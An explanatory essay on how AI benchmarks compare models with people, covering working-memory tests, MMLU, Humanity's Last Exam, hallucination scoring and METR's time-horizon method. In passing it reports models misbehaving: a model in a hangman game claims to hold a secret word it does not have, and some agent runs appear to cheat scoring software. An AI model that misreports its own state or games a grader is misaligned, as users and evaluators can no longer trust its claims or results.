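Suppose a person chooses a number and answers honestly. If they choose 7 in 40% of conversations, they will answer yes to "Is it 7?" 40% of the time. Because they always choose exactly one number, the percentages of yes answers for the ten numbers must add up to 100%. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 5%, because they almost always answered no, whatever the number.

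A few models came close to 100%, but this doesn't prove that they had chosen a number. A model that chose one number and kept it would have a total near 100% in every range. One version of GPT-4o totaled 108.5% for the numbers 1 to 10, but 218% for 1 to 3 and only 8% for 1 to 20.

The second experiment is weaker evidence about working memory. GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. It contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. But when the researchers told it the object with every question and supplied the correct rankings of objects, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. It no longer had to hold anything in memory, so most of the contradictions must have another cause.

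In a third experiment, models had to imagine four numbers, rearrange them through a series of steps, and set one aside. The steps ensure that the last remaining number equals the one set aside. Most models that answered directly got this right in less than 6% of 150 attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, was right every time. It could choose actual numbers and work through the steps in text.

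Huang and colleagues call this a way around the limitation, because it turns a memory task back into reading. They attribute the limitation to the models' architecture. Their experiments show that the tested models did not keep a hidden choice, but they don't rule out that a model of this type could learn to. Written reasoning may be good enough for a user, as long as the harness doesn't delete it between turns, along with any number the model chose there.

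The problem persists in newer models. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) includes a game in which GPT-5.1 said it had chosen a secret five-letter word and ruled out the letter A. When the player paused the game and asked it to be honest, the model wrote that it had no word. A model's description of itself is weak evidence about how it works, but this one fits the experiments. A person who hosted hangman this way would either be cheating or have forgotten the word.

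### GPT-5's four points out of ten

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines ten abilities, including working memory, into one score for AI systems. It defines working memory as maintaining, manipulating and updating information in active attention, and divides it by the kind of material.

| Material | Points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 | 2 | 2 |
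| Sound | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Images and video | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A mixture | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 2 | 4 |

GPT-5 scores 4 out of 10 in total, but its memory is either good or poor for each kind of material except the mixture, where it is mediocre. A system with full marks for text and sound and none for anything else would also score 4, as would one with full marks for images alone. Someone choosing software to summarise written reports needs the text score, and someone who wants to analyse phone calls needs the sound score, because the total would mislead them both.

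It is also unclear what the score for each part measures. A model can reread the text it is supposed to remember, so the full marks for text are the hardest to interpret as memory. A low score for images might come from poor vision, because a model can't remember a detail it never recognised. GPT-5 scored zero for sound but got 6 of 10 points for auditory processing elsewhere in the same battery, so an inability to hear doesn't fully explain the zero.

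The total also depends on how the scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) converts the four parts to percentages: 100, 0, 25 and 50. Their ordinary average is 43.8, more than the original 40% because images no longer count double. The paper also gives a geometric mean of 1.9, to penalise very weak areas. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so the 1.9 implies that the calculation replaced the zero with a tiny number, about 0.0001. Replacing it with 1 would give 18.8.

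GPT-5's zero for sound also no longer describes AI in general. In *RAIL*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models that accept audio and compared them with 24 people on a subset of the questions. One memory task was to follow a spoken list while the speaker added, removed and moved items. The models averaged about 55% on memory, but their scores varied more there than on any other ability. People led the models in auditory processing and in answering without lengthy reasoning, but Jin, Wang and colleagues don't report a lead for memory.

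### Can the same score mean the same ability?

Measurement invariance, the condition that a test measures the same thing in the same way in two groups, has a precise definition. For any level of ability θ,

P(score | θ, person) = P(score | θ, model).

A test measures the same thing in people and models only if a person and a model with equal ability have the same chance of getting each score. Psychologists often check this with the equation score = τ + λθ + error, where θ is ability, τ is the expected score when θ is zero, and λ is how much the expected score rises with each unit of θ. Both τ and λ must be the same for people and models.

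In forward digit span, a model that can copy the string doesn't need to hold it in memory, so its score hardly depends on memory and λ is close to zero. That would explain why Gemini Nano got the same forward span as much more capable models. Invariance fails here, and adjusting the norms can't fix it. An adjustment would work if models merely had a higher τ, for example because the text format added two digits to every model's span, since a researcher could then subtract those two digits.

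For other tasks, researchers can check whether scores are related in the same way among people and among models. Hou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.32 between digit span and n-back in people, which suggests that the two tasks draw partly on the same ability. In models, the correlation was 0.08, but with only 54 models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.34. That range includes the human value, so the lower correlation doesn't establish that invariance fails. Many of the models also come from the same families, so the true uncertainty is larger.

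Another correlation in their study gives firmer evidence. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the word, which may name another colour. Models got a written label for the colour instead of coloured ink. Digit span correlated with this task at 0.44 in models and 0.06 in people, a difference the researchers found reliable. The two tasks seem to share something in models that they don't share in people, perhaps the ability to follow instructions about text.

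No people took the text versions of these tasks, so a difference between people and models could come from the format. A useful next experiment would be to give people the n-back task with every earlier letter still on the screen. If they rarely mistook lures for matches, the models' errors would look like a real difference between models and people in how they select information. Similar errors in people would make the case for a shared limitation much stronger. Deleting each letter after the model has read it would be less informative, because an ordinary language model would have only its own notes left.

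Someone who just wants to use a model can argue that how it finds an answer doesn't matter. If a clinic needs the latest blood pressure reading from a record, it makes no difference whether the model remembered the number or looked it up. This is a good reason to judge a model by its results on the task itself, under the conditions in which it will work. Millière and Rathkopf's objection to requiring human-like methods also supports judging models this way.

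Psychologists use a percentile on an IQ test to predict how someone will do on things they haven't tested. Those predictions work because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo scored 150 on the working-memory index and 50 on the perceptual-reasoning index. About one person in a thousand in the WAIS-IV norm sample has a gap that large in that direction. Anyone who had used the first score to predict the second would have been badly wrong. Models have since become much better at interpreting pictures, but no one could have predicted that from the human norms either.

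Among models, scores on some tests can still predict scores on others. Hou and colleagues found that a single dimension, closely tied to model size, accounted for 39% of the variation across their 13 tasks. Researchers could use such relationships to estimate an untested model's performance, but they would have to derive them from data on models. The WAIS-IV working-memory index would be of little use for this because nine of the ten models tested in 2024 scored between 139 and 150.

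## Knowledge: one person, all people, and the cost of guessing

A score on a knowledge test can mix breadth, depth and reliability. Breadth is the number of fields in which someone can answer questions, and depth is how hard the questions can get before the answers go wrong. Reliability is recognising and admitting what one doesn't know. A family doctor knows more areas of medicine than a heart surgeon but less about hearts, and a reliable family doctor knows when to refer a patient to the surgeon.

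Nobody has time to learn more than a few fields well, so people specialize. A language model trains on text from nearly every field, which gives it a large advantage over any one person on a test that covers dozens of subjects, though it may have none over a team of specialists.

### One specialist, fifty specialists and a model

Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions in 50 subjects. A specialist scores 90% in one subject and 35% in each of the other 49, for an average of

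(90 + 49 × 35) / 50 = 36.1%.

A panel of fifty specialists, each answering only the questions in their own subject, scores 90%. A model that scores 85% is 5 points behind the panel but about 49 points ahead of any one specialist taking the whole test alone. To average 85% alone, a person would have to score 90% in at least 46 of the 50 subjects.

The panel's lead depends on sending each question to the right specialist. The right specialist has a 90% chance of answering correctly and the wrong one has a 35% chance, so the panel would drop to the model's level if it misdirected one question in eleven. In practice, someone with an unfamiliar problem often doesn't know which kind of specialist to ask.

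An average of 85% also doesn't show how deep the model's knowledge is. If the model scores 85% in every subject, each specialist outscores it in their own field. If it scores 98% in half the subjects and 72% in the other half, it outscores 25 specialists in their own fields and scores well below the other 25.

### MMLU's estimated experts

MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark from 2020 that covers 57 subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) reports that crowdworkers without specialist training got 34.5% right, when guessing would give 25%. It estimates expert accuracy at about 89.8%, but no group of experts earned that score.

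Some MMLU questions come from real exams with published results. On the US medical licensing exams, for example, a test taker at the 95th percentile gets about 87% right. The researchers used the 95th-percentile score for each exam, made "an educated guess" where they had no such figure, and combined the results into an estimate of 89.8%. The method isn't precise enough to justify the decimal place.

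The estimate describes a panel whose members are each near the top in a different exam. A person at the 95th percentile overall would score lower. Suppose the average score on every exam is 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the 95th percentile on each exam is 86.4%. If the same people took all 57 exams and each person's scores were unrelated across exams, strong and weak subjects would mostly cancel out, and the 95th percentile of their overall averages would be only 72.2%. With a correlation of 0.5 between exams, it would be 81.7%. Even that is generous, because it assumes everyone has studied for every exam.

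By January 2026, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Scale Labs describes models as having reached or exceeded "human level performance" on MMLU and GPQA. For MMLU this is now true by either standard, but any model that scored 40% had already exceeded the crowdworkers' standard. MMLU also does little to distinguish the leading models now that they all score above 90%. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, has since removed MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, from its overall index, The Decoder reports.

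### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) because tests like MMLU had become too easy for models. Its 2,500 public questions cover more than a hundred subjects and come from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds, and another requires translating the Palmyrene text on a Roman tombstone.

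Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question still qualified if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this check, and human reviewers then chose among them.

| Model | HLE score | Conditions |
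|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | Used to select the questions |
| o1 | 8.0% | Used to select the questions |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | Released after the exam |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | Only the 2,158 questions without images |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | With tools |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | With tools |

The first three scores come from the exam's makers, the fourth from Artificial Analysis, and the last two from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026. The differences in conditions make it hard to tell how much of the rise came from better knowledge. Tools can supply facts or calculations that a model lacks. But Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 with safeguards that send many biology questions to a less capable model, which may have lowered the score.

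#### Choosing questions that models fail

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI acknowledge that the low early scores were "partially by design". This design, called adversarial selection, discards questions that models answer correctly, and it can create a human lead where none exists. Suppose a model and a panel of specialists each know the answers to 500 of 1,000 questions, and the panel is equally likely to know an answer whether or not the model knows it. If a benchmark maker discards the 500 questions that the model answered correctly, the model knows none of the rest and the panel knows about 250, so the panel leads by about 50% to 0%. Discarding the questions that the panel got right would have given the model the same lead.

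In practice, the models used to filter the questions score a little above zero because their answers vary between runs. o1 scored 8.0% on questions it had mostly failed earlier. Some of those right answers were probably luck, and the exam's makers warn against treating small changes near zero as progress.

Selection distorts later models' scores less. A new model whose gaps are unrelated to the old models' gaps would score close to its true level, but one that shares some of those gaps would score too low. Contamination could make scores too high, because the questions are public. We can't tell from the scores which effect is larger.

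Adversarial selection can also make a model look more overconfident than it is. On HLE, models have to state how confident they are in each answer. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. But if a benchmark keeps only the questions that model got wrong, the model will be right 0% of the time at 90% confidence, an error of 90 points. In the published results, the four models used to filter questions had calibration errors of 83% to 89%, while the four other models had errors of 50% to 75%. DeepSeek R1 and o1 had almost identical accuracy, but R1, which was not used as a filter, had an error of 73%, compared with 83% for o1, which was. The models differ in other ways too, so selection may explain only part of this gap.

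A benchmark maker could avoid the problem by choosing questions without looking at how people or models answer them. If that makes the questions too easy, it would help to filter them with one set of models and compare people only with other models, preferably from different developers.

#### The missing human score

The published HLE results list only models. The exam's makers describe a gap between models and the "expert human frontier" but give no measured score for that frontier. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning in models, puts human experts' average accuracy above 90% but doesn't describe any test that produced the figure.

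That figure is also hard to reconcile with the answer key. After auditing samples of 200 questions, the exam's makers estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. Someone who always gave those experts' preferred answers would therefore score about 84.6%. With 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the disagreement rate runs from about 10% to 20%, which puts that person's score between about 80% and 90%. For experts to average above 90%, they would have to agree with the key more often than the audit suggests.

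The answer key may have more errors in some subjects. FutureHouse, a research organisation, judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers to be wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's makers estimated about 18% for a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. Their estimate rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, but they argued that a single reviewer can easily miss an old paper that supports the answer. By either estimate, Fable 5.2's 74.2% is closer to the highest score a knowledgeable test taker could expect than to 100%.

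A person who knew only one field could not come close to 74.2%. A chemist who answered every chemistry question correctly and left the rest blank would score 7%, less than o1. A mathematician who did the same with the mathematics questions, which make up 41% of the exam, would score 41%. To cover the whole exam, a panel would need specialists in more than a hundred subjects who had not written any of the questions.

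The exam's makers claim that high accuracy would demonstrate "expert-level performance" on questions with definite answers. This is reasonable if "expert" means a specialist answering in their own field, but only data from such specialists could confirm it. The makers add that a high score alone would not suggest that a model can do independent research.

#### HLE-Diamond

HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the exam, has 1,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, half test reasoning and half test knowledge, and models answer them without tools. Unlike the total score, separate scores for the two halves would show whether a model mainly knows more facts or is better at working out answers.

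Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026). Anthropic reports 67.7% for the same model on the original exam, but with tools. The questions and conditions were different, so the scores are almost equal by coincidence. In its list of benchmarks, Artificial Analysis describes HLE-Diamond but gives no human score.

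### The cost of guessing

On tests like MMLU and HLE, a wrong answer costs no more than a blank one, so a test taker who doesn't know should always guess. Outside a test, a wrong answer can be much worse than none. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a blank 0 and a wrong answer −w. Someone with probability *p* of being right gains *p* − w(1 − *p*) on average by answering, so answering is worthwhile only if

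*p* > w / (1 + w).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (w = 1), the test taker should answer when at least 50% sure. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, as a wrong drug dose might, they should answer only when at least 90% sure.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark from Artificial Analysis that penalises wrong answers with w = 1. The original version had 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in business, law, health and other fields. One asks for the heating value of a type of coal product, to one decimal place. Models get no tools, and the instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each answer as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). Two measures follow from these counts:

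hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, when it doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November 2026 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). It reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (both in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

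Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but one has a hallucination rate of 59% and the other 4%. On the remaining 40 questions, the first gives 0.59 × 40 = 23.6 wrong answers and the second gives 0.04 × 40 = 1.6.

| Out of 100 questions | Rate of 59% | Rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | 24 | 2 |
| Partially correct or not attempted | 16 | 38 |
| Net score | 36 | 58 |

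An ordinary accuracy ranking would rank these models equally, but the first would far more often mislead someone who relied on its answers. Of its 84 correct or wrong answers, 24 (29%) are wrong, compared with 2 of 62 (3%) for the second. Readers could easily mistake the 59% for the share of all answers that are false, which is about half as large in this example.

The hallucination rate can also mislead when reported without accuracy. A model that answered 90% of questions correctly and guessed wrong on the rest would have a rate of 100%, but would give only 10 wrong answers per 100 questions. In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% but gave about 22 wrong answers per 100, because it answered only 16% of questions correctly.

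#### Which model is better depends on the harm

Artificial Analysis' figures are enough to calculate how many right and wrong answers each of three leading models gave. Numbers marked "about" are calculated from rounded figures.

| Out of 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 68 | about 22 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | about 65 | about 17 | 48 |
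| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | about 59 | about 5 | 54 |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model in the November results, but its hallucination rate works out to about 69%, even higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's. Compared with Gemini 4 Carbon, it gave about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. Fable is therefore ahead only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. A writer who collects ideas and checks every fact might prefer Fable, while someone who can't check the answers should probably prefer Gemini.

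Jackson and colleagues set the penalty w to 1, which they acknowledge is harsh. A model that never answered would have scored 0 and ranked fourth against the 36 models they tested in 2025. The instructions also don't state the penalty, so a model that guesses when it is 40% sure may be using a different standard for when to answer rather than misjudging what it knows.

Reliability can change without much change in knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. In October it replaced the questions with a harder set of 3,000, so the later rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models got worse. Among the open-weight models that Jackson and colleagues tested, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less.

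Reliability also varies by field. In the same 2025 tests, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall score and the best net score in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 had the best net score in business, and Grok 4 had the best in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital that chose a model by overall score would have missed the best one for health questions.

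#### No human baseline for guessing

Jackson and colleagues report no human baseline, and Artificial Analysis compares models only with one another. We therefore don't know whether people would guess more or less often than these models. How the questions were chosen would also complicate a comparison, because the researchers tested candidate questions on models to make sure they were hard enough, and the October update removed questions that had become too easy for models.

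A useful baseline would test specialists outside their own fields as well as inside them, because the hallucination rate depends on what people do when they don't know the answer. Suppose the specialist from the 50-subject example gets 90% of the questions in their own subject right and the rest wrong, and leaves the other 49 subjects blank. Out of 100 questions, they would have 1.8 right answers, 0.2 wrong ones and 98 blanks. Their hallucination rate would be 0.2 / 98.2, or 0.2%, far lower than any leading model's, but their net score would be only 1.6 because they answered in just one subject. Real specialists would probably guess more often, especially in subjects close to their own, where they know enough to make a plausible guess.

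## Long tasks: measuring difficulty in human working time

Most of the tests described so far use items that a person can finish in minutes. Much paid work takes hours or days, and one early mistake can spoil the result. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long skilled professionals take to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

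### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first measures each task's length by hiring professionals to do it as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models, and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. One very slow person raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. METR estimates that using ordinary averages would increase its task lengths by about 25%.

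Version 1.1 of the test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from questions that take people seconds to projects that take them more than 20 hours. Each model attempts each task several times, in a harness that lets it use tools, and software scores the answers. People then review any runs in which the model seems to have cheated the scoring software.

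The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t))).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which determines how steeply the chance of success falls as the length doubles. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. METR chooses the h and b that best fit the model's successes and failures.

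The same curve gives the 80% horizon. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so b × log₂(h / t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. For a model with a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6, log₂(h / t) is 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.31. The 80% horizon is therefore 240 / 2^2.31, or about 48 minutes.

| Task length | Predicted success, if h = 4 hours and b = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% |
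| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

In METR's original results, the 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons. The gap is wider for a model whose success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. The 50% horizon would badly mislead someone who needs fairly dependable results.

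METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. One of the method's main authors estimates that measuring it would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with almost none of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could succeed on 99% of them, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### What a time horizon doesn't mean

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people, not how long a model can work alone. METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks, not as one long task.

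A model's time horizon does not show whether it will succeed on a particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again on most of these tasks would therefore give the same outcome.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data for 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result. If the runs were independent and the curve fitted to success against task length gave the right probabilities, this would have happened in only about 60% of cases. Two tasks of the same length can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

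The working times come from people new to the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, because they start without knowing the code or earlier conversations about it. An employee who has worked on the same software for years might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that employee does in a day.

Horizons also vary greatly between fields. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

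Human working time can also be a poor guide to what is hard for models. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests models on everyday computer work and estimates how long each task would take a skilled user. Of the tasks that were easiest for people, only 11.1% were easy for models and 44.4% were hard. The match was closer for tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% of which were also hard for models. A single time horizon for these tasks would hide many failures on short, simple work.

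### The people behind the task lengths

METR's participants are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are a reasonable reference group for someone deciding whether to hire a contractor. The best engineers at AI companies would be faster, so timing them instead would shorten the measured task times and lower every model's horizon.

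METR leaves out attempts in which people gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. According to METR, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But if a competent person works for six hours without finishing, the task probably takes more than six hours. Ignoring such attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failed attempts into account and found that the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

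Some tasks have no usable human times, so their lengths are estimated. According to METR, only 5 of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or longer had measured times. Across the whole suite, 29% of the task lengths are expert estimates. Where METR could compare estimates with measured times, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four, so a task estimated at 12 hours could easily take 3.

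These errors probably inflate the horizons of the strongest models. The tasks listed as longest are there partly because someone overestimated their length, so a model that solves them gets credit for longer tasks than it completed. METR tried to correct for this and found that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 might fall by 25% to 40%, with a great deal of uncertainty. Counting failed attempts raises the horizon, so neither correction alone can show whether the published figures are too high or too low.

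### Wide intervals and a steadier trend

METR first reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main authors wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Version 1.1 included more long tasks and changed the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours.

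The interval widened again for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. To locate the task length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need plenty of tasks that it fails, and Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test suite had few of these for Opus 4.6. None of the suite's tasks was longer than 30 hours. METR warned in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos, that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with these tasks.

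Another problem is that the curve's shape can make a model's 50% horizon fall when its results improve. As an experiment, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, so occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

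A handful of tasks can also make a large difference to a model's measured horizon. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while the same change altered the horizons of most other models by 5% to 10%. Readers should therefore not conclude much from a 20% difference between two models' horizons.

The growth rate of horizons is better established than any single horizon. If every task really took half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon would be half as long, but the time horizons take to double would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that this doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if the error grew with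 task length, for example because METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers.

The choice of tasks matters more. METR's original data showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the original task suite and 131 days with the new one, version 1.1. METR attributes the shorter doubling time to older models scoring lower on the new suite and newer models scoring higher. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the new suite than on the original, while that of one version of GPT-4 was 57% shorter.

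Doublings of the time horizon aren't necessarily equal improvements, either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard as those that take 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

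### The November 2026 update

METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November 2026. It evaluates public models on abilities that matter for AI research and reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

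*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is more than twice the old suite's 16-hour limit. Faisal also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year. At the original doubling time of seven months, horizons would grow a little over threefold in a year.

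The models did much worse when the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error on tasks where software can check the answer, such as programming, but this is much harder when success is difficult to define or slow to confirm. The horizon of a week applies to tasks that software can check, so it is weak evidence that a model could plan a week of research.

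Data from inside AI companies also suggest that estimates based on METR's chart are too long for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with OpenAI's and Google's figures for the length of real tasks their models complete. At 80% success, the METR-based estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam used horizons inferred from a general index of model ability rather than METR's own measurements. But METR itself warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than ordinary work, with clear instructions and definite criteria for success.

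### Where the human and model curves cross

People fail at tasks too, so a model's 50% horizon doesn't show whether a person would have done better. If we fit the same kind of curve to METR's original participants, their 50% horizon is 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's 137. An alternative is to find the task length at which the two curves cross, which is where the higher success rate switches between the model and people.

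To find it, we can write the logarithm of the odds of success as a − b × log₂(t), with t in minutes. For the participants, a is 2.55 and b is 0.39. For GPT-5, a is 4.1 and b is 0.58. The two are equal when

log₂(t) = (4.1 − 2.55) / (0.58 − 0.39) = 8.16,

which gives about 286 minutes, or 269 with unrounded figures. GPT-5 was therefore more reliable than the participants on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours and less reliable on longer ones. Its success rate started higher but fell faster.

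The method fails when the two slopes are nearly the same, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same slope as people, and the calculation put the point where their curves cross at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. This figure means only that Opus 4.5 did better than the participants at every task length tested.

The participants may not have done their best. METR paid them extra for speed or success, but its researchers have cautioned that the incentives were too weak for the success rates to serve as a standard of human performance. The fitted curve gives people only about a 22% chance of completing a 16-hour task. If better-paid participants would have completed half of such tasks, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 would fall from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes.

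The assumption can also change which model looks better. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max crossed the human curve at 440 minutes with the actual participants, far below Opus 4.5, but at 39 minutes with the hypothetical ones, slightly above Opus 4.5. The crossing point measures how a model's reliability compares with people's, which a fixed 50% horizon can't do. But until someone repeats the timing with people who have a strong reason to finish, the crossing point depends too much on guesses about participants' motivation.

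### RE-Bench: the same time budget for both

The time horizon does not measure how long the model worked. RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, compared people and models given equal time. It has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster. On these tasks, 61 experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each. The starting solution that everyone receives scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, so partial progress earns a score in between.

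| Total time per task | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best models scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best model |

The models made progress quickly and then stalled, while people started slowly but kept improving. The models were far ahead at two hours and people were ahead at 32, so the comparison depended on how much time was allowed. The 32 hours in the last row are the total over several separate attempts, with the best result counted, rather than one person's continuous work.

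The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, and their successors are much better at these tasks. METR's time horizon suite includes five of the seven tasks, scored as pass or fail. Claude Opus 4.5 passed one of them in every run. On the other four, according to METR, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%, 25% to 100%, 25% to 86%, and 50% to 100% between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

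These newer results don't show whether experts would still lead after 32 hours, because passing only requires reaching a fixed threshold, and a person with more time might go well beyond it. To find out, researchers would have to run the longer time budgets again with current models and people, and compare their full scores.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured how much more a newer AI model helps people than an older one. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Everyone had an AI model, so the study doesn't show how people would have done without one.

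### GDPval: blind comparisons of finished work

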